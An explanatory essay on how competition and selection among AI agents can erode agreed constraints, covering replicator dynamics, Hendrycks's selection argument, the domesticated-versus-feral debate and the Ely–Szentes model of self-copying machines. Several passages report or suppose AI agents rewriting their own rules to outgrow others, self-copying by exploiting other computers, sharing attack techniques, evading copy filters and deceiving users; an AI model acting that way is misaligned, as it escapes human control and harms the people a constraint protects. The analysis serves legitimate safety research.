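# How Competition and Selection Among AI Agents Affect the Stability of Agreed Constraints

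## Agreed constraints, competition and selection

An agreed constraint is a rule that a group of agents accepts at the start and that requires each of them to give something up. The agents can be AI systems, or the companies and states that rely on them. Examples are an arms limit between two countries and a promise among AI companies to test a system before they release it. Such a rule can become unstable when the parties to it also compete with one another. A party that breaks the rule keeps what it would have given up, and if it can use that to grow, rule-breakers come to make up more and more of the group. The rule may then stop having any effect, even though no one has repealed it. Evolutionary game theory, the mathematical study of how ways of behaving spread or die out in a population, can be used to work out how fast that happens and what could prevent it.

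In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang models the problem as a small artificial economy in which AI agents run farms. Half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, so no farm can make beer alone. Each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm, and if both agree to trade, both get beer. Each agent then gives some of its beer to humans to consume and invests the rest in expansion. A fixed number of farms dies each round, and existing farms win the new ones with odds proportional to what they invested. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that won it.

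Suppose every agent starts with the instruction to send half of its beer to humans. As long as they all do, none has an advantage. If one agent's instructions then change so that it sends nothing, it has twice as much to invest as its neighbours. It is therefore twice as likely as any of them to win each new farm, and the farms it wins also send nothing. Chassang ran such an economy with language-model agents that began with a sharing rule and no way to enforce it, and the sharing eroded quickly. No human steps in to stop this, because the model deliberately leaves out human control to see whether the agents could police one another.

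A few everyday words have technical meanings in models like this one. Agents belong to the same *type* if they follow the same rules, so the farms above are of two types, sharing and selfish. The *fitness* of a type is the rate at which it is copied, expanded or imitated. Fitness does not measure how good a type is, since the selfish farms have the higher fitness and leave humans with nothing. *Selection* is a change in the make-up of a population caused by differences in fitness between types. *Mutation* is any change in an agent's rules between one round or generation and the next. Biologists usually keep the word for random changes, but here it also covers an agent deliberately editing its own instructions after noticing that it could grow faster.

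Competition and selection are different. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that competitive pressure can exist where nothing adapts. Two chess programs with fixed code compete in every game, but neither changes, however often it loses. Selection begins when someone discards the losing program and makes more copies of the winner.

### The replicator equation

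The standard description of selection is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978. In words, a type's share of the population grows if its fitness is above the population's average and shrinks if its fitness is below it, and the change is faster the larger the gap and the more of the type there already is. In symbols, for a type i with share xᵢ and fitness fᵢ, in a population with average fitness F:

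dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − F)

F is the average fitness, weighted by each type's share of the population, so it changes as those shares change. Chassang's version divides the right-hand side by F, because the number of farms in the model is fixed and new farms only replace dead ones. This division affects how fast the shares change but not in which direction.

If every trade goes through and every farm produces one unit of beer, a farm's fitness is the fraction it keeps, which is 0.5 for a sharing farm and 1 for a selfish one. Here p is the share of sharing farms, and a turnover is the time in which as many farms die as there are farms. According to the equation, p falls by about 1 percentage point per turnover at p = 99% and by about 17 at p = 50%. The decline is slow at first because there are hardly any selfish farms to expand.

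The same pattern appears in a simpler example where keeping a rule is a smaller disadvantage. Agents that keep the rule leave 10% fewer successors per generation than agents that break it, such as 1.8 instead of 2. If 99% of the agents keep the rule at first, there are 99 keepers for every breaker, and that ratio falls by 10% each generation.

| Generation | Keepers per breaker | Keepers' share of the population |
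|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% |
| 10 | 34.5 | 97% |
| 20 | 12.0 | 92% |
| 30 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 44 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 60 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 87 | 0.01 | 1% |

The two types are equal in number after about 44 generations, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 44 times is a little less than 1/99. At generation 20, almost halfway to parity, 92% of agents still comply, and an observer might well conclude that the rule was holding. The number of keepers need not be falling. At 1.8 successors each, they multiply quickly throughout, and their share falls only because the breakers multiply faster.

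Starting closer to unanimity helps less than one might expect. If 99.9% of the agents keep the rule at first, parity comes after about 66 generations, and at 99.99% after about 87. Each tenfold cut in the number of initial breakers delays parity by about 22 generations. The size of the disadvantage from keeping the rule matters much more. Parity takes about 457 generations if that disadvantage is 1% per generation, but fewer than seven if it is 50%.

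The replicator equation only changes the shares of types that are already present, so if there are no breakers, the rule lasts forever in the model. Once a mutation produces the first breaker, the arithmetic above applies. The calendar time depends on the length of a generation. Forty-four generations take about a thousand years for humans and about six weeks for software that its operators replace every day.

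The example makes the strong assumption that keeping the rule carries a 10% disadvantage whatever the other agents do. Fitness often depends on who else is in the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* traces this idea to the biologist R. A. Fisher's account of the sex ratio, in which members of the rarer sex can expect more grandchildren, so the ratio settles at equal numbers. This kind of dependence is the main reason to hope that an agreed constraint can last. If agents that keep the rule can hinder those that break it, breaking it may reduce fitness more than keeping it does, as long as keepers are common. The 10% should also be read as a net figure. A company that keeps a safety promise may win customers by doing so, and if it wins enough of them, keeping the promise is no disadvantage and selection does not work against it.

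### Two ways for competition to defeat a rule

Competitors may break a rule that all of them want kept. The classic model is the prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose two AI companies have promised to test their systems before release. Testing costs a company 2 more than it gains from its own tests, but is worth 3 to the other company, because an accident anywhere in the industry drives away everyone's customers. The table gives the payoff to the company that is choosing.

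| | The other company keeps the rule | The other company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 1 | −2 |
| Break the rule | 3 | 0 |

If the other company keeps its promise, breaking yields 3 and keeping yields 1. If the other company breaks its promise, breaking yields 0 and keeping yields −2. Breaking is better by 2 in either case, so two companies that both reason this way each get 0 when they could have had 1. The online introduction *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the general form, in which keeping a promise gives the other player a benefit b at a cost c to oneself. Each player gets b − c if both keep their promises and 0 if both break them. If only one keeps its promise, the keeper gets −c and the breaker gets b.

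In a large population of such companies, paired at random and with payoffs determining fitness, breakers always earn 2 more than keepers, so their share rises. The average payoff equals the share of keepers. It is 1 when everyone keeps the rule, 0.5 when half do, and 0 when nobody does. The population therefore becomes poorer at each step as selection favours the better-paid breakers.

An enforceable agreement can fix this. Suppose the companies sign a contract that fines any company 3 for breaking the rule. A company that breaks the rule now gets 0 if the other keeps it and −3 if the other breaks it, while a company that keeps the rule still gets 1 or −2. Keeping the rule is therefore better by 1 in both cases. Every company has a reason to sign, because it expects 1 with the contract and 0 without it, and nobody pays the fine if they all keep the rule. Someone still has to detect violations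 and collect the fines, which is a real practical difficulty, but no company wants the outcome in which they all break the rule.

The situation is different when some competitors, such as the selfish farm, have no use for the rule. If 100 farms compete for the same new plots and all but the selfish farm send half of their beer to humans, the selfish farm has an almost 2% chance of winning any given plot. Its chance would fall to 1% if it joined the rule or if all the others dropped it. The selfish farm therefore does best when every other farm keeps the rule, and no contract binding all 100 farms would be better for it than the status quo.

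The keepers could pay would-be breakers to comply, but only for a while. In the example where compliance reduces growth by 10%, they would have to give each would-be breaker at least enough to replace the growth it loses by complying. Its line would then grow as fast as before, while the payments would slow the keepers' growth. With 99 keepers for each paid agent, each keeper gives up only about a thousandth of the growth at stake, but when the two groups are equal in size, each keeper gives up another tenth. The deal would therefore have to limit the size of the paid group, and a competitor that cares only about growth has little reason to accept such a limit while its share is increasing. The keepers' remaining option is to change the contest itself, by refusing to deal with such competitors or by preventing them from arising or growing, but the power to do that creates its own dangers.

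The replicator equation includes fitness but not motives, so in this model a company that breaks a promise with regret spreads at the same rate as one that never cared about it. The difference matters for choosing a remedy. One rough test of motive is to offer a binding rule that covers everyone and that everyone can verify. A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome the rule, while one that profits from others' restraint should stall. But a company may also refuse because it doubts that the verification would work.

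Companies also benefit when they all keep the testing rule, whereas farms that all send beer to humans gain nothing in terms of expansion, because the beer leaves the farm economy. Chassang contrasts this with research by Boyd and colleagues (2003) on human societies, where punishing shirkers leaves the punisher worse off but sustains cooperation that makes the whole group more successful, so groups with punishers can outgrow groups without them. A group of sharing farms has no such advantage over a group of selfish ones. A rule that protects outsiders is therefore harder to sustain than one that protects the group that keeps it, and many of the rules people would want AI agents to keep are meant to protect outsiders.

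### What can be selected

The farms suggest that selection acts on whole agents, and the simplest case is copying. An operator whose agent performs well can run a thousand more copies of it, and each copy inherits the original's rules, minus any it has dropped.

An agent's written instructions can also spread without the agent. Chassang calls the principles an agent consults when it makes decisions its constitution. In the simulation, this is a list of at most ten short principles that the agent revises after every round. Another agent can copy a sentence from this list into its own, much as one company copies a useful paragraph from another's contracts. Chassang thinks this is closer to what happened in the recent attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reports do not suggest that agents made full copies of themselves, but they do describe a message board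 where agents passed on techniques and persuaded others to join in.

Selection also acts on companies. A firm whose agents skip a costly check can charge less and take customers from a firm whose agents perform it, and rivals may imitate the cheaper practice before they lose customers. Hammond and colleagues compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the forces that decide whether an organism survives and reproduces, because these choices determine which AI models people use, copy or ban. Selection can therefore also favour a rule, as when regulators ban models that break it.

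Finally, Chassang suggests that the analysis extends to governments that comply with international agreements, though the mathematics fits this case less well. The replicator equation describes very large populations, whereas a treaty may have five parties that matter, none of which will be copied or replaced. Instead, states' relative strength changes, as do the policies they imitate. It seems safer to use the equation here as a guide to the direction of pressure, not to predict when changes will happen.

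A rule can survive in one of these places and disappear from another. For example, a company may keep a safety promise in its charter while its agents, which revise their own instructions to perform better, gradually lose the sentence that implemented it.

### How the question arose

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits R. C. Lewontin with being the first to use game theory explicitly to study evolution, in 1961. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry that selection might strip a future civilisation of what it values. Bostrom imagined digital minds that can copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that spend time on art, play or friendship grow more slowly, so minds that drop these things gradually take over, until a technologically impressive society may contain nobody whose life is worth living. Bostrom argued that under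 some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits selection favours. Such a policy would need a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

The blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. It describes more than a dozen cases, from arms races to cancer, in which competitors give up something of value for an advantage that vanishes once all of them have done the same. In one case, rats live on an island that has run out of spare food. A sect of rats stops making art to spend more time foraging, fewer of its members starve, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander names four things that have held such processes back so far: spare resources, physical limits, the need for firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination.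 He predicts that technology will weaken these restraints.

The essay does not separate the two situations described above, but the difference matters in its rat example. If every rat would rather live on an island with fewer rats and more art, an enforceable limit on litters would suit them all. If the foraging sect cares only about its own numbers, it would reject the limit, and the artists would have to impose it.

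One reply, Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, found the essay too pessimistic and proposed relaxing its apparent assumption that behaviour is 100% selfish to just 95%. Whether a little decency is enough depends on what the decent agents can do, not on how many of them there are. In the table of generations above, 99% of the agents begin as keepers and the rule still fails, because the keepers do nothing except keep it. They might do far better if they had some way of responding to breakers, so the reply is partly right.

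Researchers have since applied the argument to AI systems. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour selfish AI agents. El and Zou later borrowed Alexander's image for the title of their paper on competing AI agents, "Moloch's Bargain", as Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* recounts. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list selection pressures as one of seven risk factors in systems of many AI agents. They warn that training or choosing agents by their performance relative to others could favour deceptive or aggressive ones, since one agent's loss is then another's gain. They also note that software can change much faster than organisms, because developers can rewrite and recombine its parts almost at will.

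Their report also stresses the intensity of selection, meaning how quickly agents adopt their peers' successful behaviour, or how quickly users and developers replace one agent with another. Researchers can measure this intensity, but the result usually holds only for the population and setting in which they measured it. The 10% in the example above is an assumption, and researchers would likewise have to measure the actual figure for any real group of AI agents.

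## Whether natural selection acts on AI agents

Chassang designed the economy so that selection acts on its farms. Companies decide which real AI systems to train, release and withdraw, so it is less obvious that selection acts on these systems, or that it would favour agents that break their rules.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known case that natural selection acts on AI agents. It argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, because selfish agents will outcompete them. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, a lion that kills its rivals'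 cubs has more cubs of its own, so the behaviour spreads even though no lion is trying to spread it.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection can apply to software because it can meet three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The selection pressure comes from competition between companies and between armies. Those that hand more decisions to AI agents gain an advantage, and they relax their checks after months without a visible error.

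In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. The less constrained agent can do everything the other can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better. That seems right if nobody can tell the two agents apart. If customers and business partners can, they may refuse to deal with the agent that is willing to cheat, and it may lose more than it gains from its extra options.

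In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the argument lacked a formal model. Hendrycks does appeal to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait z changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w Δz)/W

Here w is an agent's fitness, W is the average fitness and Δz is the difference in z between an agent and its successors. The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of changes made during copying. Let z be 1 for an agent that keeps a rule and 0 for one that breaks it. Suppose 90% of agents keep the rule, and each keeper leaves 1.8 successors while each breaker leaves 2. Selection then lowers the keepers' share by 1.0 percentage points in a generation. If developers retrain a tenth of the breakers' successors to keep the rule, the other term raises the keepers' share by 1.1 points. Each breaker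 then leaves 1.8 successors that break the rule, which gives it no advantage over a keeper, who leaves 1.8 that keep it.

The Price equation holds for every population, whichever trait prevails, so it cannot show that selfishness will prevail. A model can show this only if it specifies what determines fitness and how traits change during copying. Cowen's complaint was therefore fair, but such models now exist, including Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026).

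### Variation, inheritance and unequal copying

AI agents vary, and Hendrycks expects them to keep varying because users will adapt them to different needs. Unlike most variation in organisms, this variation does not come from copying. Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own weights, the numbers set by training, makes a perfect copy. A line of such copies can therefore multiply forever without evolving.

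Hintze also built very small language models that reproduce less exactly. Each model emits text that is both the program that trains its offspring and the text the offspring learns to emit. In one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and all the others died, because nearly any error in the code breaks the program. Hintze then added comments, which the computer copies but never runs. A harmless misspelling appeared in one model's comments, and all 20 of its offspring inherited it.

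Language models can therefore evolve in principle, and Hintze found that selection improved them. Selection also lowered their mutation rates, and a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its own rate to zero. Reproducing by teaching an offspring is still too difficult and expensive for large models. Most variation among today's agents arises because people, and sometimes agents, deliberately change models, instructions and tools.

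Hendrycks needs inheritance only in the sense that each version resembles the one before, and AI models easily meet that condition. Even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. But a new model may write code like its predecessor and still differ in whether it keeps a particular rule. Selection can erode an agreed constraint only if later versions inherit the tendency to break it.

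Some agents also clearly spread more than others, but it is harder to tell which traits help them. Hendrycks lists usefulness, but also merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off and gaining influence. The historical evidence is that AI systems became harder to inspect over time. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program of 1997, followed explicit rules. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and large language models later showed abilities that their developers had not expected. Competition favoured performance over transparency in this history, so it can erode a safety property. The history does not show that competition also favours selfishness, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but no more self-serving.

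### Tame and feral systems

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant in biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich argue that it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

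Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. A population can be close to the textbook case in some respects and far from it in others. The table applies the dimensions they discuss to AI development at the end of 2026.

| Dimension | Textbook natural selection | AI development today |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional errors | Perfect for weights, looser for instructions and memories |
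| Source of variation | Many small, undirected changes | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Effect of a small change on fitness | Usually small | Often small for instructions, often fatal for program code |
| Separate reproductive line | Yes, as with egg and sperm cells | Partly: companies keep the weights and discard running copies |
| Source of inherited traits | One or two parents | Many sources, including rival companies' products |
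| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Its traits, but also its owner's money and customers |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

AI development is far from the textbook case in most rows, but not every difference protects a rule. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when improvements pass freely between lineages. But bacteria also pass genes to one another, and this helps them spread antibiotic resistance. If a sentence lets agents drop a rule, the rule may disappear sooner when they can copy that sentence from unrelated agents than when they can only inherit it.

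Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. They call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. They think domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, much as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

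Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to answer the objection that a market might still produce selfish agents that no single company wanted. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators insist on it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but point out that breeders produced tame animals for thousands of years without knowing genetics.

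The comparison with breeding is reassuring only about traits the breeder wants. A company wants its agents to obey it, but it may not want them to keep a burdensome rule it has agreed with its rivals, and an obedient agent will break that rule when the company says so. Competition then selects among the companies. Passengers can stop flying with a dangerous airline, but the people harmed by a broken AI agreement may not be customers of any AI company. Boudry and Friederich therefore have a good answer to the fear that AI agents will become selfish by default, but a weaker one to the fear that agreed constraints will erode.

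They also argue that AI systems outside human control might escape blind selection, because intelligent agents could plan their own successors. This could be true of a single agent without rivals. But if several such agents compete, those whose successors spread fastest will make up a growing share of the population, whatever the others planned.

### Evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels examine whether natural selection can act on AI systems. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. Such systems must multiply, vary, pass on their traits and undergo selection. The paper distinguishes two settings in which this could happen. In a *breeder scenario*, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In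 an *ecosystem scenario*, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

Most existing uses of evolution in AI are of the breeder kind. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, which describes the PNAS paper at length, cites Promptbreeder, a system that varies the instructions to a language model and keeps the versions that work best.

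The paper's main example of an ecosystem is Tierra, which Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago. Small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time, and Ray gave them no other goal. Parasites evolved that lacked some of the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and new programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. So cheating can evolve without intelligence or intention. But these programs had no foresight and could not make agreements or plan how to enforce them, so they are a poor guide to what language-model agents could do to protect a rule.

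Müller and colleagues are less confident than Boudry and Friederich that breeders will stay in control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may also help the systems deceive them, whereas breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping from a farm. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system evade it. If a filter deletes 99 of every 100 unauthorised copies, a variant that it never detects will leave 100 times as many survivors as the others. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

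AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms because they can inherit what their predecessors learned. A developer can write what one agent has learned into the weights or instructions of all its successors, whereas a person who learns French does not have children who are born speaking it. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after an early theory of evolution.

Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate this effect in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, the environment is in one of two states each generation, and only individuals that chose the action suited to that state reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds. Suppose an action's success rate rises from 50% to 80%. A few individuals already choose it 80% of the time, and the rest still choose it 50% of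 the time.

If selection works alone, the better-adapted individuals have to multiply until they dominate. Their growth advantage per generation is

Δ = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

The wait grows in proportion to ln(1/q)/Δ, where q is their initial share. Making them a thousand times rarer adds about 36 generations. If there are none at the start, the population never adapts, because the model leaves out mutation.

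Now suppose the others can learn, and what they learn and pass on closes a fifth of the remaining gap in each generation. They close 90% of the gap within 11 generations, even if nobody was well adapted at the start. Learning has to be fairly effective to improve on selection alone in every case. If it closed only a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, selection alone would be faster in the long run, provided some individuals were well adapted at the start.

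Lo and Zhao also let agents try several variants of themselves and keep the best. This speeds adaptation further, but the gain depends on how much a single attempt can achieve. If one attempt can close at most a fifth of the gap, even unlimited attempts can only double the speed of the learners above.

When agents inherit what others have learned, an agreed constraint loses much of the delay that protects it while rule-breakers are rare. Agents that keep the rule can learn to break it, so rule-breaking can spread without the original breakers having to outgrow them. Developers can use the same process to teach agents to keep the rule, but they must measure success correctly. Lo and Zhao show that if an evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants only makes agents reach that behaviour sooner.

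### How close an ecosystem scenario is

Boudry disputes the paper by Müller and colleagues but agrees with several of its points. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry complains that debates about AI risk neglect natural selection, and accepts that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems resembles the one between domestication and ferality. In a letter to PNAS that summer, "Domesticated, not feral", Boudry agreed that uncontrolled AI evolution would be a serious threat but said the paper overstated how close it is.

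In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledged that evolution had not produced this ability, but argued that the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Given the stakes, they wanted regulators to act before the danger was certain.

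In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, and that too much caution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy led to more deaths from fossil fuels. Boudry also denies that language models deceive anyone in their own interest, because a model's future spread does not depend on whether its deception succeeds. Even so, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

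The claim about deception seems too strong. If users rate flattering answers more highly, and developers train the next model on those ratings, a tendency to mislead users can persist because it earned high ratings. The developers control reproduction throughout, so this is selective breeding gone wrong rather than natural selection, but it can still erode a rule about honesty.

Self-copying is also weaker evidence than it first appears, since exact copies of weights do not evolve. But a working agent usually also has instructions and memories that can be edited. If the agent copies these along with its weights, and the copies revise them, later generations can inherit different instructions and memories even though the weights never change. Humans still supply and maintain the hardware. The leading companies' development of new models looks like breeding, while "ecosystem" is a more plausible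 description of agents that are already at work and can change one another's instructions.

### Telling the scenarios apart

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter to the same journal, proposed a check for individual deployments. An inspector would ask whether agents can start new instances by themselves, and whether their instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later instances. The inspector would also ask how these inherited parts can change, whether any pressures favour some variants over others, and whether the agents have access to outside resources such as cloud computers. Developers would have to keep records of each agent's lineage.

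A well-run breeding programme could have most of these properties, so the lineage records are most useful as evidence of whether humans are in control. If humans are breeding the agents, every running agent traces back to a human decision or a human-set limit on copying. Agents that nobody authorised, or that run on servers nobody knew they had rented, suggest an ecosystem instead.

An operator can also compare its ratings of the agents with how widely each variant spreads. If variants that it rates poorly keep spreading, something other than its ratings is selecting them. Some lineages take over by luck, so the comparison needs a control in which performance has no effect on copying. In the simulation *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), the leading lineage ended with 93% of the agents on average in one market, compared with 32% in the control.

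A more direct test is to withdraw a variant and see whether it persists. Under a breeder's control, its instances stop and its instructions do not reappear in agents whose operators never installed them. The result may differ between parts of the same system. A company can fully control its model's weights while its agents exchange techniques on a message board, as agents reportedly did in the attack on Hugging Face. The weights are then in a breeder scenario and the instructions are close to an ecosystem one, so whatever spreads on the board could change an agreed constraint that exists only in the instructions.

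## What happens when rule-breaking cannot be seen

Agents that keep a rule can respond to rule-breakers only if they can identify them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) analyzes how much this matters in a model economy where profit-seeking firms use AI to make goods for people and to make more AI. A machine that makes too many copies of itself can therefore spread at people's expense.

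### Machines that make machines

Each firm owns one machine, made up of hardware and the software that runs it. The firm buys electricity, and the machine turns it into output. A single number, h, describes the software. The machine devotes its first h units of output to new machines and the rest to goods for people. Every new machine carries a copy of its maker's software. Machines last one round, and the supply of electricity is fixed. Firms decide how much electricity each machine gets, so humans can always unplug a machine.

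People do best when h is 1, so that each machine makes one copy to replace itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods. This one-copy limit represents an agreed constraint. For example, suppose an economy has 100 units of electricity, and a machine that uses e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. People then get the most goods from 100 machines that use one unit each. Each machine produces two units of output, one for its replacement and one for goods.

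Suppose a copying error produces some machines with h = 1.5. With one unit of electricity, each of these self-promoting machines makes an average of 1.5 copies of itself and only half a unit of goods.

Ely and Szentes call AI transparent if buyers can tell exactly which software a machine runs. Machines with different software can then sell at different prices. In the example, a unit of goods, a standard machine and a unit of electricity each cost 1. The owner of a standard machine spends 2 on the machine and its electricity, and earns 2 from the goods and the new machine it makes. If nobody will pay for copies of the self-promoting machine, its owner has to spend 1 on electricity to earn only 0.5 from goods, so the owner leaves it off and it has no successors.

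Transparency allows this outcome but does not guarantee it. The market also clears if every machine sells for 1, whatever its software. The owner of a self-promoting machine then earns 0.5 from goods and 1.5 from copies, which covers the costs, so the machine runs at full power and spreads. Keeping such machines out therefore also requires buyers to act on what they can see. Ely and Szentes prove only that some prices keep every self-promoting machine out.

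If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. Self-promoting machines then multiply while standard ones only replace themselves. A state is *evolutionarily stable* if the population can return to it after a small, one-time invasion by any other type. (Ely and Szentes have a slightly weaker requirement, that the invaders remain a negligible share.) The only such state in the example has 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough for one replacement and leaves nothing for people. A machine that made any goods for people would leave less than one successor, and no machine has enough electricity to leave more than one.

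### Why a little noise matters

Real buyers would know something about a machine without knowing everything. In the main version of the model, they see a reading of how many copies a firm's machine made, with a random error of at most a in either direction. A standard machine always gives a reading between 1 − a and 1 + a. Suppose that buyers scrap all the copies whenever the reading falls outside this range. A machine with h above 1 then leaves, on average,

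h × G(1 + a − h)

surviving copies, where G(x) is the chance that the error is no greater than x. The formula gives exactly 1 when h is 1. The question is whether it rises or falls as h increases slightly.

Let the error be at most 0.1, with small errors likelier than large ones (a triangular distribution).

| Copies made (h) | Chance that buyers scrap them | Average surviving copies |
|---|---|---|
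| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.10 | 50% | 0.55 |

Doubling the excess doubles the gain but quadruples the risk, so buyers stop large cheats while small ones spread. More accurate readings make the profitable cheats smaller but never eliminate them. Ely and Szentes conclude that if transparency is at all imperfect, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines.

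The theorem identifies where the economy can settle, but not how quickly it gets there. In the example, even the most successful cheat needs about 140 rounds to double its numbers relative to standard machines. If the errors were ten times smaller, it would need about 14,000 rounds. Good monitoring could therefore protect a rule for a long time without making it stable.

The result also depends on the distribution of the error. Ely and Szentes assume that its probability density is continuous, so errors close to the maximum are very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would scrap the copies of a machine with h = 1.01 in 5% of cases, and that machine would become less common.

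A less technical assumption is that buyers never penalise a reading that a standard machine could have produced. In equilibrium they assume every such machine is standard, so they have no reason to pay less for it. A regulator could be stricter. In the triangular example, scrapping every machine with a reading above 1.05 would remove 12.5% of standard machines but 18% of those with h = 1.01, and this difference more than cancels the advantage of the h = 1.01 machines. Imperfect monitoring can therefore protect the rule if someone is willing to punish some agents that have kept it.

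*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post on the paper, welcomed it for finally offering a formal model. The post suggested several changes, including letting costs rise with scale, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, and offering the machines contracts instead of only destroying deviant ones. Contracts could not help in the current model, because fixed code determines what each machine makes regardless of any reward. They might help with language-model agents, which can respond to an offer, but whoever gives the reward must still be able to observe the behavior being rewarded.

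### Visible and hidden preferences

Economists studied this problem in people before they studied it in machines. In their "indirect evolutionary approach", agents act on their preferences, but selection depends on the payoffs they receive. A preference can spread even if acting on it directly lowers an agent's payoff, as long as others can see the preference and treat the agent better because of it.

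The testing promise from the prisoner's dilemma above shows how. If both companies keep the promise, each gets 1. If both break it, each gets 0. If only one keeps it, the keeper gets −2 and the breaker gets 3. Suppose there are two types of company, matched at random. Opportunists always break the promise. Keepers want to keep it when matched with other keepers, even though they could gain 2 more by breaking it.

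Keepers that can identify opportunists break the promise with them and keep it with one another. If keepers cannot tell the two types apart, a keeper that wants to keep the promise with other keepers must keep it with everyone.

| Share of keepers | Visible: keeper's payoff | Visible: opportunist's payoff | Hidden: keeper's payoff | Hidden: opportunist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
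| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0 | −1.7 | 0.3 |

When types are visible, keepers do better than opportunists whatever their share of the population, so selection favours them. The preference works as a commitment, because a keeper gives up 2 in each deal with another keeper but would not get the deal without the preference. When types are hidden, opportunists always get 2 more than keepers, as breakers did in the original game.

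Ely and Yilankaya proved a general version of the negative half in 2001. If preferences are hidden, evolution can settle only on a Nash equilibrium of the underlying game, an outcome where no player could raise its own payoff by acting differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is for both players to break the promise. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed the result in a more general model in 2007.

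They also showed that if preferences are visible and can take any form, the stable outcomes must be efficient. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* connects this to Robson's (1990) "secret handshake". Suppose everyone in a population breaks the promise and gets 0. A few mutants arise that can recognise one another. They keep the promise among themselves, earning 1, and break it with everyone else, earning 0. They never do worse than the others, so they spread. The handshake must be hard to fake, because a mutant that gave the signal and then broke the promise would earn 3.

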